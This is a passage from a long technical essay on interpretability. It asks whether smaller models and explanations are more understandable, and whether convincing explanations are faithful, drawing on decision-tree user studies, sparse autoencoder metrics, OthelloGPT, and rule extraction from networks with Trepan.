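As expected, the effect is larger for the matching pattern, about twice as large by the first measure and about ten times as large by the strictest measure on the outer squares. The abstract reports a five- to tenfold difference, which fits only the stricter measures on the outer squares. But even on those squares, the move kept more than 1 per cent of its original probability in over 92 per cent of cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that the neurons carry out the rules attributed to them, and that the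 network must also have other ways of predicting these moves.

More than half of the neurons in layer 5 have no good description. Some may follow rules with five or more conditions, which a tree of depth four can't express. Others may take part in computations spread over many neurons. Singh and colleagues also point to earlier work on circuits that track changes in the ownership of discs from move to move, which do not follow rules of this form.

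OthelloGPT is also a favourable case because Othello has exact rules that people already know, which supply both the vocabulary for the trees and a standard for judging them. Researchers have neither for an ordinary language model, so they would first have to find the equivalent of "mine", "theirs" and "empty" for whatever the model is doing.

### One prompt at a time

For language models, the most ambitious attempt to connect the parts is the attribution graph, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2025. They replace the model's neurons with features from a second network, run a single prompt, and graph how strongly each feature affected the others and the final output. Where the features fail to reproduce the original activations, an error term makes up the difference, so the output still matches the original model's. Error terms have no labels, so the graph doesn't explain any influence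 that passes through them. Anthropic acknowledged that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short, simple prompts.

An attribution graph resembles the path that one case takes through a decision tree. A path can be clear and still reveal little about the tree. For example, every position in which White's king is in check passes through the idle test in wkchk, and each of the 34,062 paths, read on its own, includes the rook's safety among the reasons. Only a reader who compared many paths would notice that the test always has the same answer.

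Combining graphs from many prompts would help, but it requires finding out what switches each connection on and off. A feature may affect the output in one context and be irrelevant in another, as with a rule late in a list, and the conditions that matter may appear only in prompts that nobody has tried. Singh and colleagues also point out that a replacement model for a large language model is hard to evaluate because nobody knows what the true features are, which is one reason they used Othello.

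The number of combinations is another obstacle. Layer 5 of OthelloGPT has 2,048 neurons, so testing each one alone takes 2,048 experiments, testing every pair takes about 2.1 million, and testing every group of three takes about 1.4 billion. Most of these groups will have nothing interesting in common, but Shapiro had to add an attribute for interfering plans, which shows that an important fact can be about a pair rather than either member alone. Weight-sparse transformers should make the search easier, since most of their neurons aren't directly connected.

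Shapiro's experts had cut down the combinations in advance. His 36 attributes, 35 with two values and one with three, allow $3 \times 2^{35}$ patterns, or about 103 billion, while a tree with seven yes-or-no tests allows only 128, few enough for an expert to think through. Only 3,196 of the 103 billion patterns ever occur in a legal position. To understand the whole program, one has to know something about which patterns these are, because a combination that never arises, such as a capturable rook in wkchk, can make a sensible-looking test pointless. This knowledge comes from the rules of chess and from the other trees, not from the meaning of the attributes.

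### What it takes to combine parts

In a tree or a rule list, a single leaf or rule decides the output for each input. To combine the parts, a reader has to know when each one applies, which depends on everything that earlier tests have ruled out. A network's neurons all act at once and their outputs add up, so the reader needs to know how much each neuron contributes as well as what it detects. A label such as "detects a capturable diagonal" doesn't include how much the neuron raises a move's probability, or whether several others would have raised it enough without it. Even perfectly accurate labels are therefore a smaller share of the full explanation for a network than for a tree.

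Interactions are a problem in both cases, and the remedy in both is to test the assembled description as well as its pieces. Shapiro could do this completely because his nine trees and 36 short routines were the entire program and he had the right answer for every position. Singh and colleagues could do it in part. Their substitution experiment is a good example to follow for other networks because it doesn't require anyone to list the interactions beforehand. If the assembled descriptions behave like the original on a wide range of inputs, they must capture the important interactions on those inputs. Otherwise, they are missing something, even if each description passed its own test.

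A description can pass such a test and still be too complex for a person to follow. Shapiro's unstructured trees were correct on all 209,718 positions, but he still considered them unreadable. He added a level of concepts between the individual tests and the final answer. A reader of the top-level tree can treat "Black has a useful way to delay promotion" as one question and ignore the seven trees behind it until they are needed.

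Accounts of neural networks mostly lack concepts like this. Researchers have named thousands of neurons and features, and they can see the model's output, but they have very few concepts that connect the two. Where they have found such concepts, it has helped. Gao and colleagues explained the bracket circuit using an intermediate concept, the average density of opening brackets in the text so far, which let them predict a mistake that no description of a single neuron would have suggested.

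It is not yet clear who could supply such concepts for a large model. Shapiro's experts knew chess and still needed weeks for an endgame with four pieces. Gaines's graph suggests that a program can find some of the structure by itself once it has the right vocabulary, which is encouraging if features turn out to be the right vocabulary for networks. But a network need not divide its work the way an expert would, and an intermediate concept imposed for convenience may hide the kind of interaction that "interfere" had to repair. Researchers therefore need to test each proposed concept as they would a proposed circuit, by replacing everything beneath it with a single value, running the whole model, and looking for cases in which the answer changes.

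## Does a smaller model or explanation mean a more understandable one?

Replacing many parts with one concept also makes an explanation shorter. Researchers have often used shortness as a stand-in for understanding because a program can count leaves, active features or edges, while measuring understanding requires human participants. Rudin's formula includes a penalty for size, the sparse autoencoder's formula includes one for activity, and Gao and colleagues compare circuits by their number of edges. Pazzani complained in 2000 that nobody had tested the assumption behind such measures. Several teams have since tested it on trees and rules and found that it holds only under fairly narrow conditions.

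### Timing people on small trees

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, put 98 questions about decision trees to 69 people. The trees sorted 101 animals into seven classes, such as mammals and reptiles, so nobody needed special knowledge, and they had between 3 and 11 leaves. Of the 69 people, 52 answered everything (26 students, 19 data-mining experts and seven other IT specialists), and the other 17 did only the first of four timed tasks:

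- Classify an animal from a table of its attributes.
- Explain which attributes would have to change for the animal to end up in a different class.
- Validate a statement about a class by checking it against the tree.
- Discover what is unusual about a few members of a class, such as birds that don't fly.

The respondents also rated how hard 11 whole trees were to understand. The average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, compared with 0.88 for the number of nodes, 0.57 for the depth of the tree, and 0.17 for the number of branches at each test. This strongly supports counting leaves, at least as a way to predict people's opinions of small trees.

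In the timed tasks, by contrast, question depth affected performance most. This is the depth of the deepest leaf that a person has to reach to answer the question. In the classification task, a greater question depth slowed people significantly in 13 of 18 comparisons and made the question feel harder in 16 of 18. Extra leaves had a weaker effect, and little or none when the answer was near the top. Someone classifying a frog reads one path and can ignore the rest of the tree. The gap between the effects of question depth and number of leaves was smaller in the validation and discovery tasks, which require reading more of the tree.

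None of these properties had a clear effect on how often people answered correctly. Fürnkranz and colleagues define comprehensibility by mistakes, so by their definition the study gives little evidence that the smaller trees were more comprehensible, although they were quicker to use and felt easier. The kind of task affected accuracy much more. People classified animals correctly 97.6 per cent of the time but found the unusual property only 72.8 per cent of the time (64 per cent for students and 89 per cent for experts). People who could apply a tree therefore did not always notice what was odd in it, and noticing oddities is closer to what an auditor of a neural network has to do.

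Piltaver and colleagues also showed people pairs of trees and asked which was more comprehensible, on a scale from −3 to 3. On average, people rated a tree with 4 leaves 1.92 points more comprehensible than one with 10. They favoured a coloured diagram over a plain-text printout of the same tree by 2.31 points, and meaningful names over meaningless ones by 1.54. Each figure comes from a single question, so the exact order of the effects is uncertain. Still, drawing style and naming, which a leaf count doesn't measure, had effects about as large as more than doubling the number of leaves.

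### Two trees with four leaves

Since question depth mattered so much, Piltaver and colleagues proposed a measure that includes it:

$$c = \sum_{l} w_l d_l$$

Here $d_l$ is the depth of leaf $l$, and $w_l$ is a weight for how much that leaf matters, such as the share of cases that reach it or the importance of its class.

Suppose one tree is balanced, with four leaves at depth 2, and another is a chain, with leaves at depths 1, 2, 3 and 3. The chain's first test settles 90 per cent of cases, the second settles 4 per cent, and the two deepest leaves take 3 per cent each. Weighted by cases, the chain's average depth is 0.9 × 1 + 0.04 × 2 + 0.06 × 3 = 1.16 tests per case.

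| Measure | Balanced tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 4 | 4 |
| Greatest depth | 2 | 3 |
| Sum of depths, all weights equal to 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Average tests per case | 2 | 1.16 |
| Average tests for the rarest 6% of the chain's cases | 2 | 3 |

The trees are equally simple by leaf count, but the balanced one is simpler by maximum depth, and the chain is far simpler by average effort. Choosing how to weight the cases in that average means deciding whose questions matter most. A clerk who handles ordinary cases all day should prefer the chain. Someone looking for faults in rare cases may prefer the balanced tree, and Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that rare cases are often where the risks lie.

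The new measure predicted opinions less well than the old one. With all weights set to 1, its correlation with the ratings was 0.74, well below the 0.97 for the number of leaves. A variant that adds up the number of branches along each path reached 0.90, or 0.94 when weighted by cases. The ratings concerned whole trees and question depth concerns one answer, so the contradiction is smaller than it seems. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) makes the same distinction, with depth limiting the explanation of one case and the number of nodes limiting the explanation of the whole model.

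Even the length of one path depends on what one counts. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) limits the number of decision steps and contrasts this with earlier work that counted distinct attributes. A path that tests whether the temperature is above 10 degrees, and later whether it is below 20, has two steps but one attribute.

### Studies that point in different directions

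In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) tested 51 business students who had no experience with these formats. The students were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with an outcome for each, than with trees or rules. They also voted tables the easiest to use. So the format mattered, whatever the effect of size.

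Reviewers disagree about what the experiment found on size. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, report that larger models led to less accurate, slower and less confident answers. Fürnkranz and colleagues report the same, but add that the relationship was weaker in parts of the study. Freitas reports the opposite. Two of the three accounts support the view that larger models were harder to understand, but a result that specialists summarise in opposite ways is weak evidence for a general rule.

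A study by Allahyari and Lavesson, also from 2011, found opposite results on two datasets. Students compared pairs of models and chose the more understandable one. (Fürnkranz and colleagues report that there were 100 students, Piltaver and colleagues 50.) The students tended to choose the larger models on a dataset about labour agreements and the smaller ones on a dataset about fitting contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson attributed the difference to the students knowing something about employment but little about contact lenses. Extra conditions can supply reasons that readers familiar with the subject recognise, but they give other readers more to keep track of.

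Familiarity is a reasonable explanation, but two datasets can differ in many other ways. The students also gave opinions without having to use the models, so they may have preferred the larger labour models only because those seemed more plausible. Their preference doesn't show that anyone would have made fewer mistakes applying the larger models.

In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 66 students who had passed a screening question on rules learned how each model worked and then used it to make two predictions. With a new method that favours small rule sets, they took less than half the time they needed with two older methods, and their accuracy was as high as with any method tested. The new method also lets one condition list several values, such as "the weather is dry or blustery", so the comparison can't separate the benefit of a smaller model from the benefit of a more compact way of writing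 it.

### What slows a reader down

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote their own rule sets so that they could vary several kinds of complexity separately. The rules described the preferences of imaginary aliens, so participants had no prior knowledge to draw on. One version recommended food and the other medicine. Participants had to predict the recommendation, check a proposed one, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether the proposal was right.

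The researchers varied the length of the rule set (2, 5 or 10 lines), the number of items in each rule's output, how often the relevant facts appeared, and the number of new concepts. A concept was a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules, such as "coughing or dizzy". A rule set could either give the combination a name, such as "unwell", or write it out each time.

| Change to the rule set | Extra seconds, medicine | Extra seconds, food |
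|---|---|---|
| Name the concepts instead of writing them out | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more item in each rule's output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more repetition of a relevant fact | 1.9 | 0.9 |

One new concept added about as much to a reader's time as five or six extra lines. Repetition had no statistically significant effect in either version, although designers of rule learners had worked to reduce the overlap between rules. Lage and colleagues write that length had a significant effect only in the food version, but by the threshold they describe, the effect in their table is significant only in the medicine version.

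None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Participants had been told to put accuracy first, so they probably responded to any difficulty by taking more time. The team recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept 367, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. The timings therefore come from people who could already handle logical rules. The failure of more than half the recruits may be better evidence of how readable rule sets are for the public than any of the timings.

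Lage and colleagues were surprised that naming concepts slowed people down. Reuse may explain why this seems to conflict with Shapiro's remedy for unreadable trees, which was to add named concepts. His names came from chess experts, and a chess player who learns what "useful delay" means can use it in thousands of positions. Lage's participants met a new alien in every question, so they had no chance to reuse the definitions. Lage and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with more familiar concepts or more frequent use. They also cite work by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster.

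### Where counting leaves stops working

In Shapiro's endgame, the smaller model was the less readable one, at least in his judgement. His unstructured trees, which he considered unreadable, averaged fewer nodes than his nine structured trees had in total. (Gaines gives 122 nodes for the structured version, while the trees in the thesis add up to 108, but both totals exceed the unstructured average.) A program that chose by total size would have picked the unstructured version.

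The nine trees have more nodes in total than the one unstructured tree of about 95, but they average 12 each, so a reader faces far less at once. This only helps if the reader can treat each sub-problem as a single question. Someone who has to open every sub-problem to follow one decision may have a longer route than in the unstructured tree. Whether a concept is worth its extra nodes depends on what the reader already knows, which a node count doesn't measure.

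Leaf count is a fair guide to how quick and easy a tree will seem when the trees being compared are small, use the same familiar vocabulary and are drawn in the same style. Piltaver and colleagues tested trees of up to 11 leaves and advise caution about extending their results to large ones. Size can still show roughly when a larger model is too big to follow, since nobody can step through 5,000 rules in reasonable time. But this means that cutting a model from 50,000 rules to 5,000 doesn't make it any more possible to step through. Among models of moderate size, organisation can matter more than a difference in the number of nodes.

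A model can also be too small to be useful. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* (Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues) studies how to train people to classify cases themselves, using rules from a decision tree. More rules give learners more knowledge but can overload them, so the researchers look for the most effective subset of rules rather than the smallest.

### The measures used for networks

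Neural network research has close equivalents of these counts. The number of active features in a sparse autoencoder limits how many parts a person must consider for one token, much as depth does for one case in a tree. The total number of features is more like the number of leaves. Circuit size is a similar count for one behaviour, and reconstruction error corresponds to a tree's error rate.

The user studies offer little guidance on how these numbers affect a reader's understanding. An autoencoder commonly leaves dozens of features active on each token, out of many thousands, while the largest tree in Piltaver's study had 11 leaves. Nobody has shown that a person who can't follow 100 active features can follow 50. The features also introduce new concepts, the kind of complexity that slowed participants the most in Lage's experiment.

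Developers of autoencoders have usually compared them by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active features. A method counts as better if it reconstructs more accurately with the same number of features. *SAEBench* (2025), by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, tested whether such gains carry over to other goals. The team trained more than 200 autoencoders and added tests such as these:

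- whether a few features are enough to detect a given concept;
- whether a written description of a feature predicts when it is active;
- whether switching off features removes a chosen piece of knowledge, or an unwanted association such as one between gender and profession.

Autoencoders that scored better on the standard plot did not reliably do better on these tests. The clearest exception was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the activations from small subsets of its features as well as from all of them. It did slightly worse on the standard measures, so developers who relied on the plot alone would have rejected it, but it was much better at keeping concepts apart, and this advantage grew with size.

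*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises doubts about reconstruction error too. It tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders reconstructed most of the variation in the data but recovered only a small fraction of the true features. The practical tests also need checking, since a benchmark can itself become a proxy, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines that problem.

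### How the pursuit of sparsity can spoil a feature

A sparser code can be a worse explanation. For example, suppose a model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and "is the word *snake*" as (0, 1). The word "sun" produces activations (1, 0), and "snake" produces (1, 1) because it has both properties.

An autoencoder that learned the two true directions would need one active feature for "sun" and two for "snake". An autoencoder could instead learn (1, 0) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). Then "snake" needs only one feature, with a strength of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly. If the words are equally common, the true dictionary uses an average of 1.5 active features per word, and the other uses 1. The penalty in the autoencoder's formula, which adds up the strengths, averages 1.5 for the true dictionary and 1.21 for the other, so training favours the wrong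 dictionary.

The first feature in that dictionary is still active on "sun" but not on "snake". A person would probably label it "starts with S", and an auditor who trusted that label would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter of "snake". Researchers call this feature absorption, and SAEBench includes a test for it. The result resembles a rule list, in which a rule may look general but have exceptions written elsewhere.

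Limiting the number of active features directly can make matters worse. With a limit of one, the true dictionary can no longer reconstruct "snake", while the wrong one still reconstructs everything, so reconstruction error favours the wrong answer as well. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an autoencoder with too few active features mixes features that tend to occur together, and that one with too many also finds mixtures. They argue that there is a correct number for a given model and body of text, and that most autoencoders in common use were set too low. If they are right, researchers need to estimate this number, and setting it too low makes the explanation shorter but less accurate.

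Circuit size has the same weakness. A program that searches for the smallest circuit is rewarded for dropping every part that the test examples don't require, including parts that matter on other inputs. Drori's pronoun circuits, for example, were small but unfaithful, and larger circuits might have been better explanations. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which more complete explanations of a recommendation system helped people form an accurate picture of how it worked.

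In all these cases, a program can improve its score either by finding a simpler account or by moving complexity somewhere the measure doesn't count. A measure may track understanding well among models that nobody has optimised for it, because those models have no particular tendency to contain complexity that it misses. But a program that searches millions of candidates for the best score will find models that do contain such complexity.

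Designers can openly, and for good reasons, make a tree smaller by using more complex tests. *Literati* (2026) describes trees in which each test can apply a whole curve to one attribute, and argues that these smaller trees are easier to work through by hand. For example, one test could send temperatures below 5 or above 30 degrees down one branch and the rest down the other. It replaces two ordinary tests, so the tree has fewer nodes, but the reader still has to make both comparisons. Plotting the curve may well help, but the lower node count can't establish whether it does, as a user study could.

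### The case for description length

Size is easiest to defend as a measure when we count everything, as in minimum description length, a principle from information theory that Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. Under this principle, the best model is the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to write down both the model and the data with the model's help. Complexity that moves from one part of this description to another still counts towards the total.

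The umbrella problem shows how it works. A simple code for trees uses one bit per node to mark it as a test or a leaf, enough bits to pick each attribute from those still unused, and one bit for the class at each leaf. The umbrella tree has eight nodes, five of them leaves, so it costs 8 + 2.6 + 5 = 15.6 bits. A single leaf that always outputs "do not use" costs only 2 bits, but one then has to list the records it gets wrong. (Stating how many there are costs the same for both models, so it can be left out.)

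With one record of each of the 12 situations, identifying the single exception takes $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits. The single leaf then takes 5.6 bits in total and is the better description. With four records of each situation, there are 48 records and four exceptions, which take $\log_2 \binom{48}{4} \approx 17.6$ bits to identify. The single leaf now takes 19.6 bits in total and the tree takes 15.6, so with this much evidence the tree's extra tests save more bits than they add.

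In Rudin's formula and the autoencoder's, someone has to make an arbitrary choice of $\lambda$, which sets how errors are weighed against size. Description length doesn't require this choice because it measures both in bits.

It also shows that a sparser autoencoder doesn't always give a shorter description. If ten independent concepts are each present half the time, a dictionary with one feature per concept has five features active on average. A dictionary with one feature for each of the 1,024 combinations has only one active at a time, so it looks five times as sparse. But identifying the combination takes ten bits, the same as answering yes or no for each concept, and the dictionary is about a hundred times as long. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) makes this kind of argument and applies it to images of handwritten digits, where features for pen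 strokes did better than features for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

Psychology also offers some support for the principle. Lage and colleagues cite Jacob Feldman's 2000 finding that how hard a concept is for people to learn is related to its logical complexity. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that some researchers regard compression as a basis of human comprehension, and that people score well on many intelligence tests by spotting patterns that compress data.

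In the "snake" example, though, a good code needs one bit to record which of the two words occurred, whichever dictionary it uses, so description length no longer favors the wrong dictionary but can't identify the right one. The shortest possible description is also impossible to compute in general, so researchers must choose a practical code, and different codes can rank models differently.

A short description can also be hard for people to follow. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow an example from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, who imagined route directions that tell a driver to take every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents. Such directions might compress the route very well, but few drivers could follow them. A code can represent "prime-numbered" as briefly as "second", even though a driver would find it harder to apply.

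How much explanation a concept needs depends on the reader. A chess player needs only the word "skewer", while someone who doesn't play needs a sentence explaining it. To predict understanding, a measure of description length would have to weight concepts according to what its readers know. Those weights have to come from experiments such as Lage's, where each unfamiliar concept slowed people by about six seconds.

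## Does an explanation that convinces experts describe what the model does?

An explanation can be short, use only concepts that its readers know, and still be wrong about the model. The evidence on trees mostly concerns a different problem, although people often cite trees and rules as proof that convincing explanations are unfaithful. A tree is its own explanation, so anyone who reads it is reading what the model does. When doctors rejected a learned tree, they doubted that it was good medicine, but they had no reason to doubt that the program followed it.

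Someone who explains a neural network has to worry about both problems. A proposed circuit for diagnosing pneumonia could be medically sound even if the network diagnoses pneumonia quite differently.

### What a path through a tree explains

Even a tree can mislead people about its reasons, because a path may include irrelevant tests, as one path through the umbrella tree did. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, use a small published tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a message:

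```
length
   long   ->  skips
   short  ->  thread
                 new        ->  reads
                 follow-up  ->  author
                                   known    ->  reads
                                   unknown  ->  skips
```

The tree predicts "reads" for a short follow-up by a known author, and the path to that prediction tests three features: the message's length, its author, and whether it starts a new thread. The third is irrelevant here. The tree would also predict "reads" if the same message had started a new thread, so its length and author are enough to determine the prediction.

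Izza and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let $f$ be the tree and $v$ the case. A set of attributes $S$ explains the answer if

$$\text{for every case } x:\quad x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(v)$$

and no smaller part of $S$ has this property. Here $S$ contains length and author.

The full path still accurately records the steps, since the program did check the thread. It is wrong only about what the answer depends on. "Faithful" can mean accurate in either respect, and the idle test in Shapiro's chess program showed the same difference between the two.

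Redundant conditions are common. Izza and colleagues found them in trees from textbooks and research papers, in the output of several learning programs, and even in trees that a program had optimised for accuracy and small size. Rudin's remedy for bad trees therefore doesn't remove this fault. Izza and colleagues warn that in medicine, an unnecessary condition could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. Their algorithms remove these conditions in negligible time.

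What remains need not be the only correct explanation. Another of their examples is a tree that classifies tic-tac-toe boards. When a board has an X in all four corners but not in the centre, the tree tests the centre, the top-left corner and the bottom-left corner. The two left corners are enough to settle the class, but so are the two right corners. Both explanations are true of the tree, although only the left corners appear on the path it followed.

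### What doctors found convincing

In the best-known case of experts rejecting a tree, Igor Kononenko found in 1993 that medical experts rejected a tree program's rules because they were too short, according to Fürnkranz and colleagues. The experts preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, a model that adds up the evidence from every attribute. These explanations showed a weight for each attribute, sorted into those for and against the conclusion.

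The doctors were choosing between two models, and each explanation described its own model accurately. Their preference may also have been sensible, since a doctor who knows that ten symptoms matter has some reason to distrust a rule that uses two.

In 2001, Michael Pazzani and colleagues had two neurologists judge rules that a program had learned. Conflict with medical knowledge seems to have mattered more to the neurologists than a rule's length. The study dealt with monotonicity constraints, which fix the direction in which an attribute may affect the prediction. For example, a rule that treated a worse memory score as evidence against dementia would break one. Experts were more willing to accept rules that respected the constraints, so the researchers changed their learning program to obey them.

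Two neurologists are a very small sample, and their acceptance mainly measured how well the rules agreed with what they already believed. Such agreement is useful when the experts are right and the data are noisy. But a program built to satisfy the experts' constraints will repeat their mistake if they are wrong, and they will still find its rules convincing.

Experts can find a model more convincing when they are shown information it does not use to decide. Gamberger and Lavrač (2003) supplemented learned rules with "supporting factors", which are attributes that differ a lot between the classes but do not appear in the rule. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these additions. The supporting factors may be true of the disease, but a doctor who thought the rule used them would be mistaken.

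### What a crowd found convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested plausibility on a larger scale, collecting 2,958 judgments from 390 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada at seven US cents per judgment. In the main experiments, participants compared two rules, usually a shorter and a longer one, and said which was more plausible and how strongly they felt. The researchers chose topics that participants could understand but not judge reliably, and told participants that they did not have to check whether the rules were correct, so the study measured how persuasive the rules were to non-experts.

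Two rules learned from mushroom data show why a longer rule might appeal. The first says that a mushroom is poisonous if it smells foul, and it covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The second requires a white veil, close gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring, and it covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The two rules perform equally well, but the second reads more like a description in a field guide.

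The table gives the correlation between a rule's length and its plausibility. A positive number means that people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

Only the results for cities and mushrooms were statistically significant. The strongest correlation is based on only ten pairs of rules, and the analysis counted all 250 judgments of those pairs as separate data points, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Still, people did not clearly prefer shorter rules in any of the four subjects.

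One possible explanation is that people misread "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites both groups, not just the people who belong to both. A reader who takes a rule's conditions that way will think that each extra condition makes the rule apply to more cases, when it makes the rule apply to fewer. To control for this, the researchers gave a second group extra screening questions in which one rule had conditions that could not all be true. The correlation for cities fell from 0.20 to about zero (−0.03), while the one for mushrooms fell only from 0.37 to 0.28.

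Misreading may therefore explain the preference for one topic but not the other. The screening also changed who took part, since the share who failed rose from 11 to 31 per cent for cities and from 13 to 44 per cent for mushrooms. Those who passed may have been more careful readers in general, which could explain part of the drop.

Another experiment added statistics to the film rules. One rule predicted that English-language films would get bad ratings, and was right about 518 of 995 films, or 52 per cent. The longer rule paired with it covered only English-language films released in 2010, and was right about 29 of 55, or 53 per cent. When people saw such figures, the percentage influenced their choice (the correlation was 0.24, compared with zero without the figures). The number of films had no detectable effect.

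Ignoring the number of cases can be a serious mistake. Suppose one rule is right in 80 of 100 cases and another in 9 of 10. By a standard 95 per cent interval, the first rule's true success rate is probably between 71 and 87 per cent, and the second's between 60 and 98 per cent. The second rule could easily be worse despite its higher observed rate, because that rate comes from only 10 cases.

Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, recommend giving counts instead of percentages, because psychologists have found that people make fewer errors with counts. Participants in the crowd study saw both and still ignored sample size, but this wasn't a clean test of the advice because the percentages could still draw their attention. Kliegr and colleagues also warn that a person who finds a rule plausible may have misunderstood it.

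In these studies, every explanation except the supporting factors shown to doctors was the model itself, so nobody except perhaps those doctors could have believed a false account of a model's reasoning. When researchers began to extract rules from neural networks, the explanation became separate from the model and could therefore be false.

### A tree that copies a network

By the mid-1990s there were many programs for turning a network into rules. A large group of them translated the network one unit at a time, on the assumption that each unit is either on or off. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, objected that units often use intermediate values and that the rules for single units may make no sense on their own. His program, Trepan, ignores the inside of the network and learns a decision tree from its answers:

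1. The network classifies all the training examples, and Trepan uses these answers in place of the true ones. The tree is supposed to copy the network, mistakes included.
2. Trepan starts with a single leaf. Whenever it creates a leaf, it makes sure that it has enough cases there, 10,000 in Craven's main experiments. If too few training examples reach the leaf, it invents cases that resemble them and satisfy every test on the path, and asks the network to classify those too.
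3. It decides which leaf to split next by estimating how much the split could improve the copy. For a leaf $N$ this is the share of all cases that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which tree and network disagree:

$$\text{reach}(N) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(N))$$

4. It splits the leaf with the test that best separates the network's answers. A test can have the form "at least two of these three conditions hold".
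5. It stops when the tree reaches a size limit, here 31 tests, or when no leaf is worth splitting. It then returns whichever version of the tree agreed with the network most often on examples it had set aside.

Because Trepan can invent cases, it can always get more examples, whereas an ordinary tree program has fewer and fewer to work with as it moves down the tree.

Craven tested the trees in six domains on cases that Trepan had not used to build them. Fidelity ranged from 89.1 per cent, for recognising a type of DNA sequence, to 96.8 per cent, for predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. In all six domains the extracted trees were also more accurate than trees that C4.5 learned directly from the data.

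The gap between fidelity and accuracy was clearest in the diagnosis of telephone faults. The tree agreed with the networks in 89.3 per cent of cases, but the networks were right in only 65.3 per cent. An engineer who found the tree unconvincing might have been right about telephone faults, even though the tree described the networks fairly well.

### What 95 per cent fidelity can hide

A tree's average fidelity over all cases is a poor guide to its fidelity on rare ones. Suppose a network screens 10,000 patients and flags 200 for a disease. A tree with 95 per cent fidelity disagrees with the network about 500 patients, who could include all 200 of those flagged. In that case, someone who used the tree to learn how the network detects the disease would learn nothing, or something false.

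More generally, if a class makes up a share $r$ of the network's answers and overall fidelity is $F$, the fidelity within that class can be as low as

$$\frac{F - (1 - r)}{r}$$

or zero if this is negative. With $F$ at 95 per cent, a class that makes up a tenth of the answers has a guaranteed fidelity of only 50 per cent. To guarantee 90 per cent, the class would have to make up half of all answers.

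Trepan's way of choosing which leaf to split can leave its decision tree a poor match for the neural network on rare cases. It scores each leaf by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases where the tree and network disagree, then splits the leaf with the highest score. A leaf that 2 per cent of cases reach, with 50 per cent disagreement, scores 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010. A leaf that 40 per cent of cases reach, with 5 per cent disagreement, scores 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020. Trepan therefore splits the common leaf first, and may reach the tree's size limit before it splits the rare one.

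Craven chose this deliberately. He thought many networks have no concise description that is accurate everywhere, so a short tree should be most accurate where cases are most common. That suits someone who wants to understand a network's ordinary behaviour. Anyone looking for rare faults needs something close to the opposite, and should at least ask for the fidelity of each class separately.

Thirty years later, some researchers still leave out the overall fidelity figure. *From MLPs to Logic*, a paper by Alsowail, Ho and Mackie for a July 2026 workshop, extracts rules from small medical networks by using a decision tree as a stand-in for the network. It defines fidelity, lists it among its reported measures, and notes that the rules do not describe the network exactly, but its results give the rules' accuracy and not their fidelity.

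Accuracy is a poor substitute for fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the network agree. For breast cancer, the network was right in 94 per cent of cases and the final four rules in 92 per cent. With two classes, the rules and the network disagree exactly when only one of them is right, so fidelity could be anywhere from 86 to 98 per cent, depending on how far their errors overlap. For diabetes, with accuracies of 77 and 73 per cent, it could be anywhere from 50 to 96 per cent.

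Alsowail and colleagues also deleted rules when doing so made the rest more accurate. Removing three of the 14 original breast cancer rules raised accuracy from 89 to 92 per cent. This is a good way to improve rules for diagnosing cancer, but the edited set could be a worse description of the network, because the deleted rules may have captured something the network does, including its mistakes.

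### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Researchers can run Trepan's tree as a model and compare it with the network on every case. A feature label is a phrase, so they need another way to score it. In one common test, a language model writes a label based on passages in which a feature is active. A language model is then given only the label and passages with certain words marked, and predicts whether the feature is active on those words. If its predictions are usually correct, the label gets a high score.

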